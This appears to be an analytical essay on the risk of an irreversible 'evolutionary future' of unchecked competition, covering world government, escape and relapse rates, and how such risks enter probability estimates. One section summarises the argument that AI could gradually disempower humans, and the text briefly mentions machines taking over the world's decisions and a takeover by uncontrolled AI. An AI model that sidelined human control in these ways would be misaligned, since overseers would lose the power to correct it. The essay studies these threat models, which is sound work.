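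The two views are partly about different periods. Branwen's worries apply to young civilisations that live on a few planets and can lose everything to one well-aimed asteroid. Wiblin agrees that humanity is extremely vulnerable while it stays in one place. Space may favour attackers at first and defenders later, in which case only those who survived the dangerous period would be able to leave an evolutionary future.

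The case for late defence also depends on how fast the weapons are. A projectile at 99.99 per cent of light speed would give about 250 years of warning instead of more than 250,000. It would need about 54 times as much energy per kilogram, which an attacker with a galaxy's resources might be willing to use. Within a galaxy, where neighbours may be only a few light-years apart, the warning would be much shorter.

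Even a perfect defence wouldn't end the race for unclaimed territory. If the first settler of a star could keep it forever, the colonists most obsessed with claiming stars might end up with most of them, and the same defences would then protect their claims.

In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have cut groups of galaxies off from each other, and each group will be safe from the others even if no one has planned for it. That is more than a million times as long as the time since farming began. The inhabitants of each group will still have to stop competing with each other. If a group contains only fitness-maximisers, the isolation will also permanently prevent anyone outside from reaching and changing it.

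### Wanting to leave without the power to

Leaving an evolutionary future would require someone strong enough to form a government, bargain for a treaty or hold territory. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans could lose that strength without a war or a sudden takeover by machines. Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need disappears. A government funded and defended by machines risks much less by ignoring its citizens.

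Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of influence effectively irreversible because the usual remedies depend on one another. Voters can use the state to restrain companies, and workers can use their importance to the economy to put pressure on the state. Culture helps both groups see what is wrong and organise against it. If people lose influence over the state, the economy and culture together, they have no means of regaining any of them. Suppose human workers produce 60 per cent of a country's output today and 2 per cent in fifty years. A general strike would halt today's economy but barely affect the future one. By the time the damage was obvious, people who objected would have lost the means to act. Competition also makes gradual restraint difficult, because firms and states that insist on human involvement fall behind.

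One reply is that people don't need to work if they own the machines. Shareholders already direct companies in which they do no work, and obedient AI systems could warn their owners about a loss of influence and help them prevent it. The *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes the best available plan similarly, as asking AI what to do and hoping "property rights hold", but doesn't present it as reassuring. Property depends on a state to enforce it, and if the state no longer needs the owners, they are relying on its goodwill.

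Another reply is that losing power need not be a disaster. At the same workshop, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that future beings will differ enormously in power and intelligence, and that we should aim for healthy unequal relationships, like the one between a parent and a child. This is an attractive goal, but competition doesn't obviously produce beings that would treat humans this way. And unlike children, who grow up, disempowered humans might remain dependent forever.

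The argument for irreversibility seems strongest if AI systems follow the incentives of competing institutions, and weakest if they reliably serve people who still want to change course. It is also specifically about human influence. Machines that had taken over the world's decisions might later stop competing and choose a much better future, and the world would then have escaped its evolutionary future without humans regaining control.

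### Would an exit hold?

An escape that ends in a relapse may achieve very little. Hanson worries that a world government would "rot". Organisms, firms, legal systems and large computer programs all tend to work less well as they age, and competition replaces the ones that decline. A world government would have no competitors to replace it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its risk of collapse is 1 per cent in the first century. It would have a 78 per cent chance of lasting 2,500 years if that risk stayed constant, but only a 3 per cent chance if rot added one percentage point to the risk every century. The government could slow the decline by making its departments or provinces compete, but it would then have to keep that competition under control.

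A world government would also need someone to enforce its rules on the enforcers. Ostrom pointed out that people who agree to monitor each other face a new collective action problem, because monitoring takes effort and everyone would prefer to leave it to somebody else. If they appoint a guard, someone has to monitor the guard. Saying that a government solves the commitment problem likewise assumes that the government will keep its own promises. The Alanya fishers avoided this problem because each fisher gained directly from driving out an intruder. A world government would be more likely to last if its officials also gained most by upholding its constitution, but nobody has shown how to arrange this for millions of years.

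Contact with another civilisation could restart the competition even if everything at home went well. A united humanity would then be one power among several, and Bostrom's argument about the playful country would apply to it. This may not matter if defence is strong by then. A world government might therefore only need to last until its successors can defend themselves against each other and outsiders, as long as it hands over territory to people who still have good values.

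A world state might also last too long. The economist Bryan Caplan warns in *The Totalitarian Threat* that a global totalitarian state could be far more stable than earlier ones. The Soviet Union collapsed partly because its leaders could see that other countries were doing better. A world state could stagnate without its leaders seeing anyone do better. Stagnation might even help it survive, because avoiding all change is easier than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

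Hanson and Caplan both consider a government without rivals, but they fear different outcomes. Both could be right, since a government can become worse at its other tasks without becoming worse at staying in power.

People in an evolutionary future would have to weigh this risk against staying where they are. Suppose, on the scale used earlier, that a free future is worth 100 and a permanent tyranny 1, and that a world government would certainly lead to one or the other. If the evolutionary future is worth 30 and nobody will ever leave it by other means, creating the government is worthwhile as long as the chance of tyranny is below about 71 per cent. If the evolutionary future is worth 60, the chance has to be below about 40 per cent. Any hope of leaving by other means would lower both figures. Assadi prefers to promote coordination among many powers, which also reduces the risk of war.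 States can leave a treaty they regret more easily than subjects can leave a world state, but this also makes it easier for a state to leave because it wants to start competing again.

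## How should irreversibility enter the probability estimate?

Assadi estimates how likely an evolutionary future is from the same three conditions that could prevent or end one. If $G$ is a world government, $C$ is strong coordination among many powers and $D$ is a strong defensive advantage, the probability of an evolutionary future $E$ is at least

$$P(E) \ge P(\text{no } G) \times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } G) \times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G, \text{no } C).$$

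The later factors are conditional because the conditions may be correlated. Whatever stops states from forming a government could also stop them from keeping treaties. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi multiplied the factors and got roughly 10 per cent, but did not give their individual values. Factors of 50, 50 and 40 per cent, for example, would produce that figure.

The 10 per cent result is a lower bound because a condition can hold without preventing an evolutionary future. If there is a 30 per cent chance of such a future even when at least one condition holds, the total probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37 per cent. The interviewer had expected a number above 10 per cent, since uncontrolled competition might seem like the default. Assadi replied that people who see it that way may expect a world government to form and then mess up.

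The calculation also assumes that humans survive and stay in control. Assadi therefore multiplies the result by one minus the probability of extinction, and would adjust it in the same way for a takeover by uncontrolled AI. If the combined chance of those disasters is 20 per cent, a result of 10 per cent falls to 8 per cent.

The paper's aim is to show how confident someone has to be to dismiss the possibility, not to establish a particular number. If the three conditions are equally probable, getting their product down to 1 per cent requires being about 78 per cent sure, for each condition in turn, that it would not hold.

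### Missing permanence and double counting

The answer depends heavily on the period the estimate covers. Suppose the three factors are 80, 70 and 80 per cent for the next 500 years, but 30, 50 and 50 per cent for all time. The product for the next 500 years is about 45 per cent, which is the chance of entering an evolutionary future from which the world might later escape. The product for all time is 7.5 per cent, which is a lower bound on the chance of never escaping, because in Assadi's model nothing can stop the competition while all three conditions are absent. Multiplying the 7.5 per cent by a further probability of irreversibility would therefore count permanence twice.

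Even "for all time" needs a time limit, because the chance that no strong defensive advantage ever exists is close to zero if the eventual isolation of galaxy groups counts as one.

Assadi's definition also makes it easy to double count, because it already requires the world to be "persistently" different. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a slide, the escape rate is 1 per cent a century, and "persistently" means for at least 10,000 years. A slide has a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long, so the probability of an evolutionary future is about 11 per cent. The probability that the world is stuck for at least 20,000 years is 11 per cent times 37 per cent, or about 4 per cent, because an evolutionary future has by definition already lasted 10,000 years and only has to last another 10,000. Multiplying instead by 13 per cent, the chance that a new slide lasts 20,000 years, would count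 the first 10,000 years twice and give 1.5 per cent, which is too low.

Stipulating that the future is irreversible, as Assadi suggests, makes the lower bound invalid if nothing else changes. The three factors set a minimum probability for all evolutionary futures, including reversible ones. Irreversible futures are only some of these, so their probability can be below that minimum. For example, if the chance of an evolutionary future is exactly 10 per cent and a fifth of such futures are irreversible, the chance of an irreversible one is 2 per cent, but the formula would still give "at least 10 per cent".

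### The repaired product

The remedy is to give irreversibility a factor of its own, and drastic loss another:

$$P(E, I, L) = P(E) \times P(I \mid E) \times P(L \mid E, I).$$

$E$ now means only that the world slides into an evolutionary future and stays there for some short minimum period. $I$ means that the world makes no lasting escape within a stated horizon, and $L$ means that the loss is drastic by a stated threshold. If the chance of a slide is at least a tenth, a fifth of slides are irreversible and half of those involve drastic loss, the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind is at least 1 per cent.

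Assadi's correction for extinction belongs in the first factor. If people die out after the slide, the competition ends but nobody has escaped, so that world counts as irreversible. A forecaster who adds this risk to a separate estimate of extinction risk must count such a world in only one of the two estimates.

The extra factors also make it easier to dismiss the possibility as an existential catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of a slide at 10 per cent and each of the other factors at 30 per cent gets an estimate below 1 per cent, without having to be confident about world government or anything else.

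Estimating the factors separately and then multiplying them would be a mistake, because they are correlated. Escaping the slide requires much the same abilities as avoiding it. Suppose coordination is equally likely to be fundamentally hard or fundamentally easy.

| | Chance of a slide | Chance that a slide is irreversible | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination is hard | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Coordination is easy | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
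| Average | 22.5% | 45% | 16% |

Multiplying the two averages gives only 10 per cent, but the true probability is 16 per cent. A world that has slid is probably one where coordination is hard, so its slide has a 72 per cent chance of being irreversible, compared with the average of 45 per cent.

Assadi similarly argues that if value erosion is mainly a worry in worlds where decision-makers have little power to shape history, people in those worlds will also have little power to prevent it. Their descendants would presumably find it hard to escape it for the same reason.

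Drastic loss tends to accompany irreversibility, but not always. Value drift can cause both, since it removes the wish to leave an evolutionary future and much of what was valuable by earlier standards. Competitors also use up more resources the longer they compete. But the people with the worst lives may have the strongest reasons to leave.

### The choice of horizon

Suppose the escape rate is a constant 0.1 per cent a century. This rate and those in the models that follow are invented to illustrate the calculation. The chance of no escape in $n$ centuries is $0.999^n$. The last column of the table shows this chance multiplied by 0.1 for the chance of a slide and 0.5 for the chance of drastic loss.

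| Horizon | Chance of no escape | Probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 99% | 5% |
| 10,000 years | 90% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 years | 37% | 1.8% |
| 1 million years | 0.0045% | 2 in a million |

The facts about the world are the same in every row, so two forecasters could agree on all of them and still publish figures that differ by a factor of about 20,000.

The top row is also misleading because it keeps the chance of drastic loss at 50 per cent. At this escape rate, the average wait is 100,000 years, which is only one five-thousandth of the time left if civilisation can last another 500 million years. Unless competitors have used up a lot of resources, people who escape then can still achieve nearly everything they could have achieved without the wait, so most of the futures behind the 5 per cent figure would not be existential catastrophes.

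A better horizon is one long enough that failing to escape within it would be a drastic loss. If a free civilisation would produce value evenly over 500 million years, an evolutionary future is worthless while it lasts, and "drastic" means losing half of that value, then the horizon should be 250 million years. The chance of no escape over that period reaches even 10 per cent only if the escape rate is below about one in a million per century. Recorded history covers about fifty centuries, which is far too short to measure a rate that low. A shorter horizon may suit someone planning for the next few thousand years, but the result would not be a probability of existential catastrophe.

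### Can the world be stuck forever?

If the escape rate is constant, however small, escape is certain given unlimited time. For the world to have any chance of being stuck forever, the rate has to fall. Let $\lambda(t)$ be the escape rate at time $t$, and let $S(t)$ be the probability that the world has not escaped by then. In a short time $dt$, the world escapes with probability $\lambda(t)\,dt$ if it has not done so already, so

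$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\lambda(t)\,S(t), \qquad S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \lambda(u)\,du\right).$$

Extending the integral over all time gives

$$P(\text{never}) = \exp\left(-\int_0^\infty \lambda(u)\,du\right).$$

The integral adds up the escape rate over all time. The chance of never escaping is greater than zero if this total is finite, and zero if it is infinite, as it is with a constant rate.

Suppose the escape rate starts at 1 per cent a century, ten times the rate in the table, but shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every ten centuries, perhaps because the people who dislike the competition are dying out. Added up over all future time, the rate comes to 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so the chance of never escaping is still $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90 per cent.

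Suppose instead that the rate starts at the same level but falls more slowly, as $0.01/(1 + t/10)$ with $t$ in centuries. Summed over all time, this rate is infinite, so escape is certain eventually. After 1,000 years the rate is 0.5 per cent a century, compared with 0.37 per cent in the previous case, and the inhabitants would have trouble telling which case they were in. The chance of no escape is still 50 per cent after a million years and 10 per cent after ten trillion. Strict permanence therefore depends on the escape rate in the very distant future, which nobody can forecast, and this is a good reason to prefer a stated horizon.

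Over long horizons, the probability of irreversibility is roughly the probability that the escape rate is extremely low, so a forecaster's uncertainty about the rate can matter more than its average. A forecaster might think it 90 per cent likely that the rate is 1 per cent a century and 10 per cent likely that it is practically zero, for instance because nobody will want to leave. The average is 0.9 per cent a century, and a world with that rate would almost certainly escape within a million years. But the forecaster should still put the chance of no escape in that time at about 10 per cent, because a world with a rate near zero would almost certainly still be stuck.

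### Relapse and lost resources

A world that escapes may relapse. Let $a$ be the escape rate and $b$ the relapse rate, both constant. In the long run, escapes and relapses must balance. If $f$ is the share of time the world is free, then $(1-f)a = fb$, which gives

$$f = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If a world escapes uncontrolled competition at a rate of 0.1 per cent a century and relapses at 0.9 per cent, it is free of such competition 10 per cent of the time. Making both rates a hundred times smaller leaves that share unchanged, but raises the chance of no escape in 100,000 years from 37 to 99 per cent. The slower world therefore looks irreversible under a test that considers only the first escape, and the faster one doesn't, although both spend the same share of time in uncontrolled competition.

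Delay can also be expensive even if the world is certain to escape and never relapses. Suppose it escapes at a constant rate $h$, while competitors use up resources at a rate $\delta$, so that a share $e^{-\delta t}$ is left after $t$ centuries. Averaging over all possible escape times, the share of resources that people can expect to recover is

$$\int_0^\infty h e^{-ht} e^{-\delta t}\,dt = \frac{h}{h+\delta}.$$

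With an escape rate of 0.1 per cent a century, this share is 91 per cent if resources shrink by 0.01 per cent a century, 50 per cent if they shrink by 0.1 per cent, and 9 per cent if they shrink by 1 per cent. In the last case the world is certain to escape eventually, but the expected loss is still about nine tenths of its original resources. The loss would be smaller if competitors left some resources untouched, as the front does in Hanson's colonisation model.

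### Leaving out the yes-or-no question

The expected-value approach that Greaves favours can handle late escapes and partial recoveries without a separate verdict on whether the future is irreversible. Let a free future be worth 100 again, and extinction 0. If an evolutionary future is worth $v$ without escape, and people can expect to recover a share $\rho$ of the difference, the expected loss is

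$$P(E) \times (1-\rho) \times (100-v).$$

If there is a 10 per cent chance of a slide into an evolutionary future worth 30, and the rates of escape and resource loss are both 0.1 per cent a century, people can expect to recover half the lost value. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 70 = 3.5, which is as bad as a 3.5 per cent chance of extinction. If resources shrink ten times as fast, the expected loss rises to 6.4. Greaves notes that people who reject expected value can use whatever measure of a prospect's value they prefer.

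Some readers will still want a probability of existential catastrophe, if only to compare it with other risks. The same model can provide one, and it also determines the time horizon, so nobody has to choose it. Suppose a loss is drastic if it exceeds 50. With $v$ at 30, the loss from escaping at time $t$ is $70(1-e^{-\delta t})$, which passes 50 after about 125,000 years. The chance of no escape by then is 29 per cent, so the probability of existential catastrophe is 2.9 per cent. If the evolutionary future is worth 60 instead, the loss can never exceed 40 and the probability is zero, although the expected loss is still 2.

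MacAskill and Assadi object to ignoring losses of that kind in *Beyond Existential Risk*, their paper for Forethought. Its target is Bostrom's rule of thumb about maximising the probability of an OK outcome. They divide the effect of an action $x$ into two parts:

$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

$P_x$ is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if one does $x$, and $K_x$ is the expected value of the future if one does $x$ and no such catastrophe happens. $P_b$ and $K_b$ are the same quantities if one wastes the time or money instead. The first term is the action's "existential impact" and the second is its "trajectory impact".

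In their example, a strong world government would eliminate a 1 per cent risk that bioterrorists kill everyone this century, but make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If a surviving civilisation is otherwise worth 100, the government's existential impact is +1 and its trajectory impact is −5. Bostrom's rule favours the government even though it does more harm than good. Anyone who wants a world government to prevent an evolutionary future should make the same comparison and count the harm from mediocre evolutionary futures as well as catastrophic ones.

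MacAskill and Assadi would prioritise "grand challenges", their term for events where people's decisions shift the expected value of civilisation's future by 0.1 per cent or more. With the figures that gave an expected loss of 3.5, reducing the chance of a slide from 10 to 9 per cent would gain 0.35, more than three times that threshold.

### How bad would it be?

The value of 30 is a guess, and people who have thought about the question disagree widely. According to Assadi in the Hear This Idea interview, Hanson expects an evolutionary future to be very good and Alexander expects it to be very bad. Assadi says Hanson's case is largely that the alternative would be worse. Hanson also thinks that a great many kinds of systems are conscious, so he doesn't share Bostrom's fear of a rich society with nobody in it to benefit. Pessimists can point to the economy of uploaded minds in Hanson's book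 *The Age of Em*, where workers might run only while they are working. Each could start rested and never feel exhausted, but a life without leisure still seems to lack something.

Assadi, whose own guess was "better than nothing", suggested two questions that could help narrow the range. The first is whether life on Earth has so far contained more happiness than suffering, since evolution produced most of it without anyone choosing it. The second is what makes a life go well. If it is having one's preferences satisfied, an evolutionary future might do reasonably well, because creatures often want things they can get in the environment they are adapted to. The interviewer objected that evolution also creates plenty of frustrated desires. If a good life requires specific things, such as listening to Beethoven, there is no particular reason to expect competition to supply them. A return to subsistence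 wouldn't settle the matter, since a population can stop growing while its members are happy.

A pleasant future could still fall drastically short of what was possible. Suppose there are a hundred possible futures, 99 worth 1 each and one worth 1,000. The average is about 11, so a future picked at random has a 99 per cent chance of being worth less than a tenth of that. Competition doesn't select for the best future, although its outcome isn't random either.

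How likely a drastic loss is depends partly on moral philosophy. MacAskill and Assadi consider the view that a civilisation's value has a low ceiling. If so, a large and fairly happy evolutionary future might be close to the ceiling, and the third factor would be small. They think this view has serious problems, partly because there seems to be no matching limit on how bad things can get. They also consider the view that the best uses of resources are over a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses. In that case, whatever competition happened to produce would be close to worthless by comparison, and the third factor would be near 1. They are agnostic about this, and the evidence is thin. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences might be extremely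 good. But most people would probably choose ten years as good as the best of their life over a one in a thousand chance of ten years of the best possible experience.

In the forum discussion *Against Maxipok*, a commenter argues that most lock-ins that move the world away from the best outcomes leave less than 10 per cent of the value otherwise possible. If that is right, an irreversible change of this kind would nearly always mean drastic loss. With 0.1 and 0.2 for the other two factors, the risk would be close to 2 per cent instead of 1. MacAskill and Assadi's best reply is that different groups may divide up space. If half the resources go to competitors who produce nothing worthwhile and half to people who use them well, the future is worth about half of what it could have been.

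They also doubt that cultural evolution will push every surviving civilisation towards a single kind of society, because future people will probably understand such pressures and be able to coordinate against them. This is more optimistic than Assadi's earlier paper, which leaves open whether that coordination will happen. Readers who share the optimism should lower their estimates of the first two factors, whatever they think of the third.

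### Tarsney's model of persistence

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether trying to improve the far future can do more good than helping people now. The benefit of keeping the world out of a bad state depends on how long it stays out and how long it would otherwise have stayed in. Tarsney calls the second duration "complement persistence", which for an evolutionary future is the same thing as irreversibility.

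The model includes "exogenous nullifying events", which cancel the difference that someone made. For example, a world that avoided an evolutionary future might slide into one later, or a world that slid into one might escape. If such events happen at a combined rate $r$, the chance that the difference still exists after $t$ centuries is $e^{-rt}$. In the model of escape and relapse, $r = a + b$, where $a$ is the escape rate and $b$ is the rate at which a free world slides. Preventing a slide therefore gains $1/(a+b)$ centuries of freedom on average. If the escape rate is 0.1 per cent a century, the average gain is 100,000 years when free worlds never slide later, and 10,000 years when they slide at a rate of 0.9 per cent a century.

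Tarsney's worked example compares spending $1 million on public health, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of extinction. The deliberately cautious assumption is that the second option would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in a hundred trillion. The table shows the good done by reducing extinction risk as a multiple of the good done by public health.

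| Nullifying events per year | If civilisation spreads through space | If it stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The figures for an expanding civilisation rise steeply because the volume of space it can settle grows with the cube of time. Reducing extinction risk is the better option if $r$ is below about 0.000135 a year for an expanding civilisation, but only if it is below about 0.000000012 a year for one that stays on Earth. An escape rate of 0.1 per cent a century, or 0.00001 a year, lies between these thresholds, so persistence could matter a great deal or very little depending on whether people settle other stars.

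These numbers are about extinction and don't transfer directly to an evolutionary future, which may have some value of its own. Its colonists might also settle the galaxy, leaving people who later escaped with much more than Earth. But Tarsney also assumes that the world's starting state no longer matters after a nullifying event. That is false if competitors have used up resources, because a world that escapes after a million years of competition has fewer left than one that avoided it. In this respect the model underestimates the loss from an evolutionary future.

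Tarsney keeps $r$ constant partly to avoid making longtermism look too good. The risk of catastrophe might fall after humanity gets through a dangerous period, which would make differences last longer. A constant rate of escape from an evolutionary future is cautious in the same way, because it rules out permanence. Tarsney also argues that forecasters should average over the rates they consider possible rather than settle on one best guess. Averaging makes the case for longtermism much stronger, but the case may then rely on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

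In a forum discussion of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020), one commenter concluded that existential risks other than extinction should be a slightly lower priority than they had thought. That makes sense if a bad society is easier to recover from than extinction, but less sense if the society has lost both the wish to change and the resources to do so.

### Do published risk estimates cover this?

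Most published estimates don't measure the chance of an irreversible evolutionary future. The essay *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites extinction estimates of about 4 per cent from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1 per cent from a survey of superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Tarsney mentions a workshop on catastrophic risks where the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. An evolutionary future could take centuries to arrive and need not involve extinction. MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, but they count good outcomes and deliberately chosen ones as lock-in. Assadi's estimate of one in ten covers only the slide into an evolutionary future, and it has no stated period.

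The essay on flourishing estimates the value of the future by multiplying the chance of "Surviving" by the value of the future if we survive. It counts any lock-in of a nearly worthless future as a failure to survive, so a forecaster who uses an extinction estimate for the first factor has to account for worthless evolutionary futures in the second. Suppose the chance of avoiding extinction is 96 per cent and the average surviving future is worth 50. The expected value is then 48. If the forecaster moves a 2 per cent chance of a worthless evolutionary future into the first factor, survival falls to 94 per cent, and the average value of the remaining futures should rise to about 51. Leaving the average at 50 would count the worthless futures twice and lower the expected value to 47.
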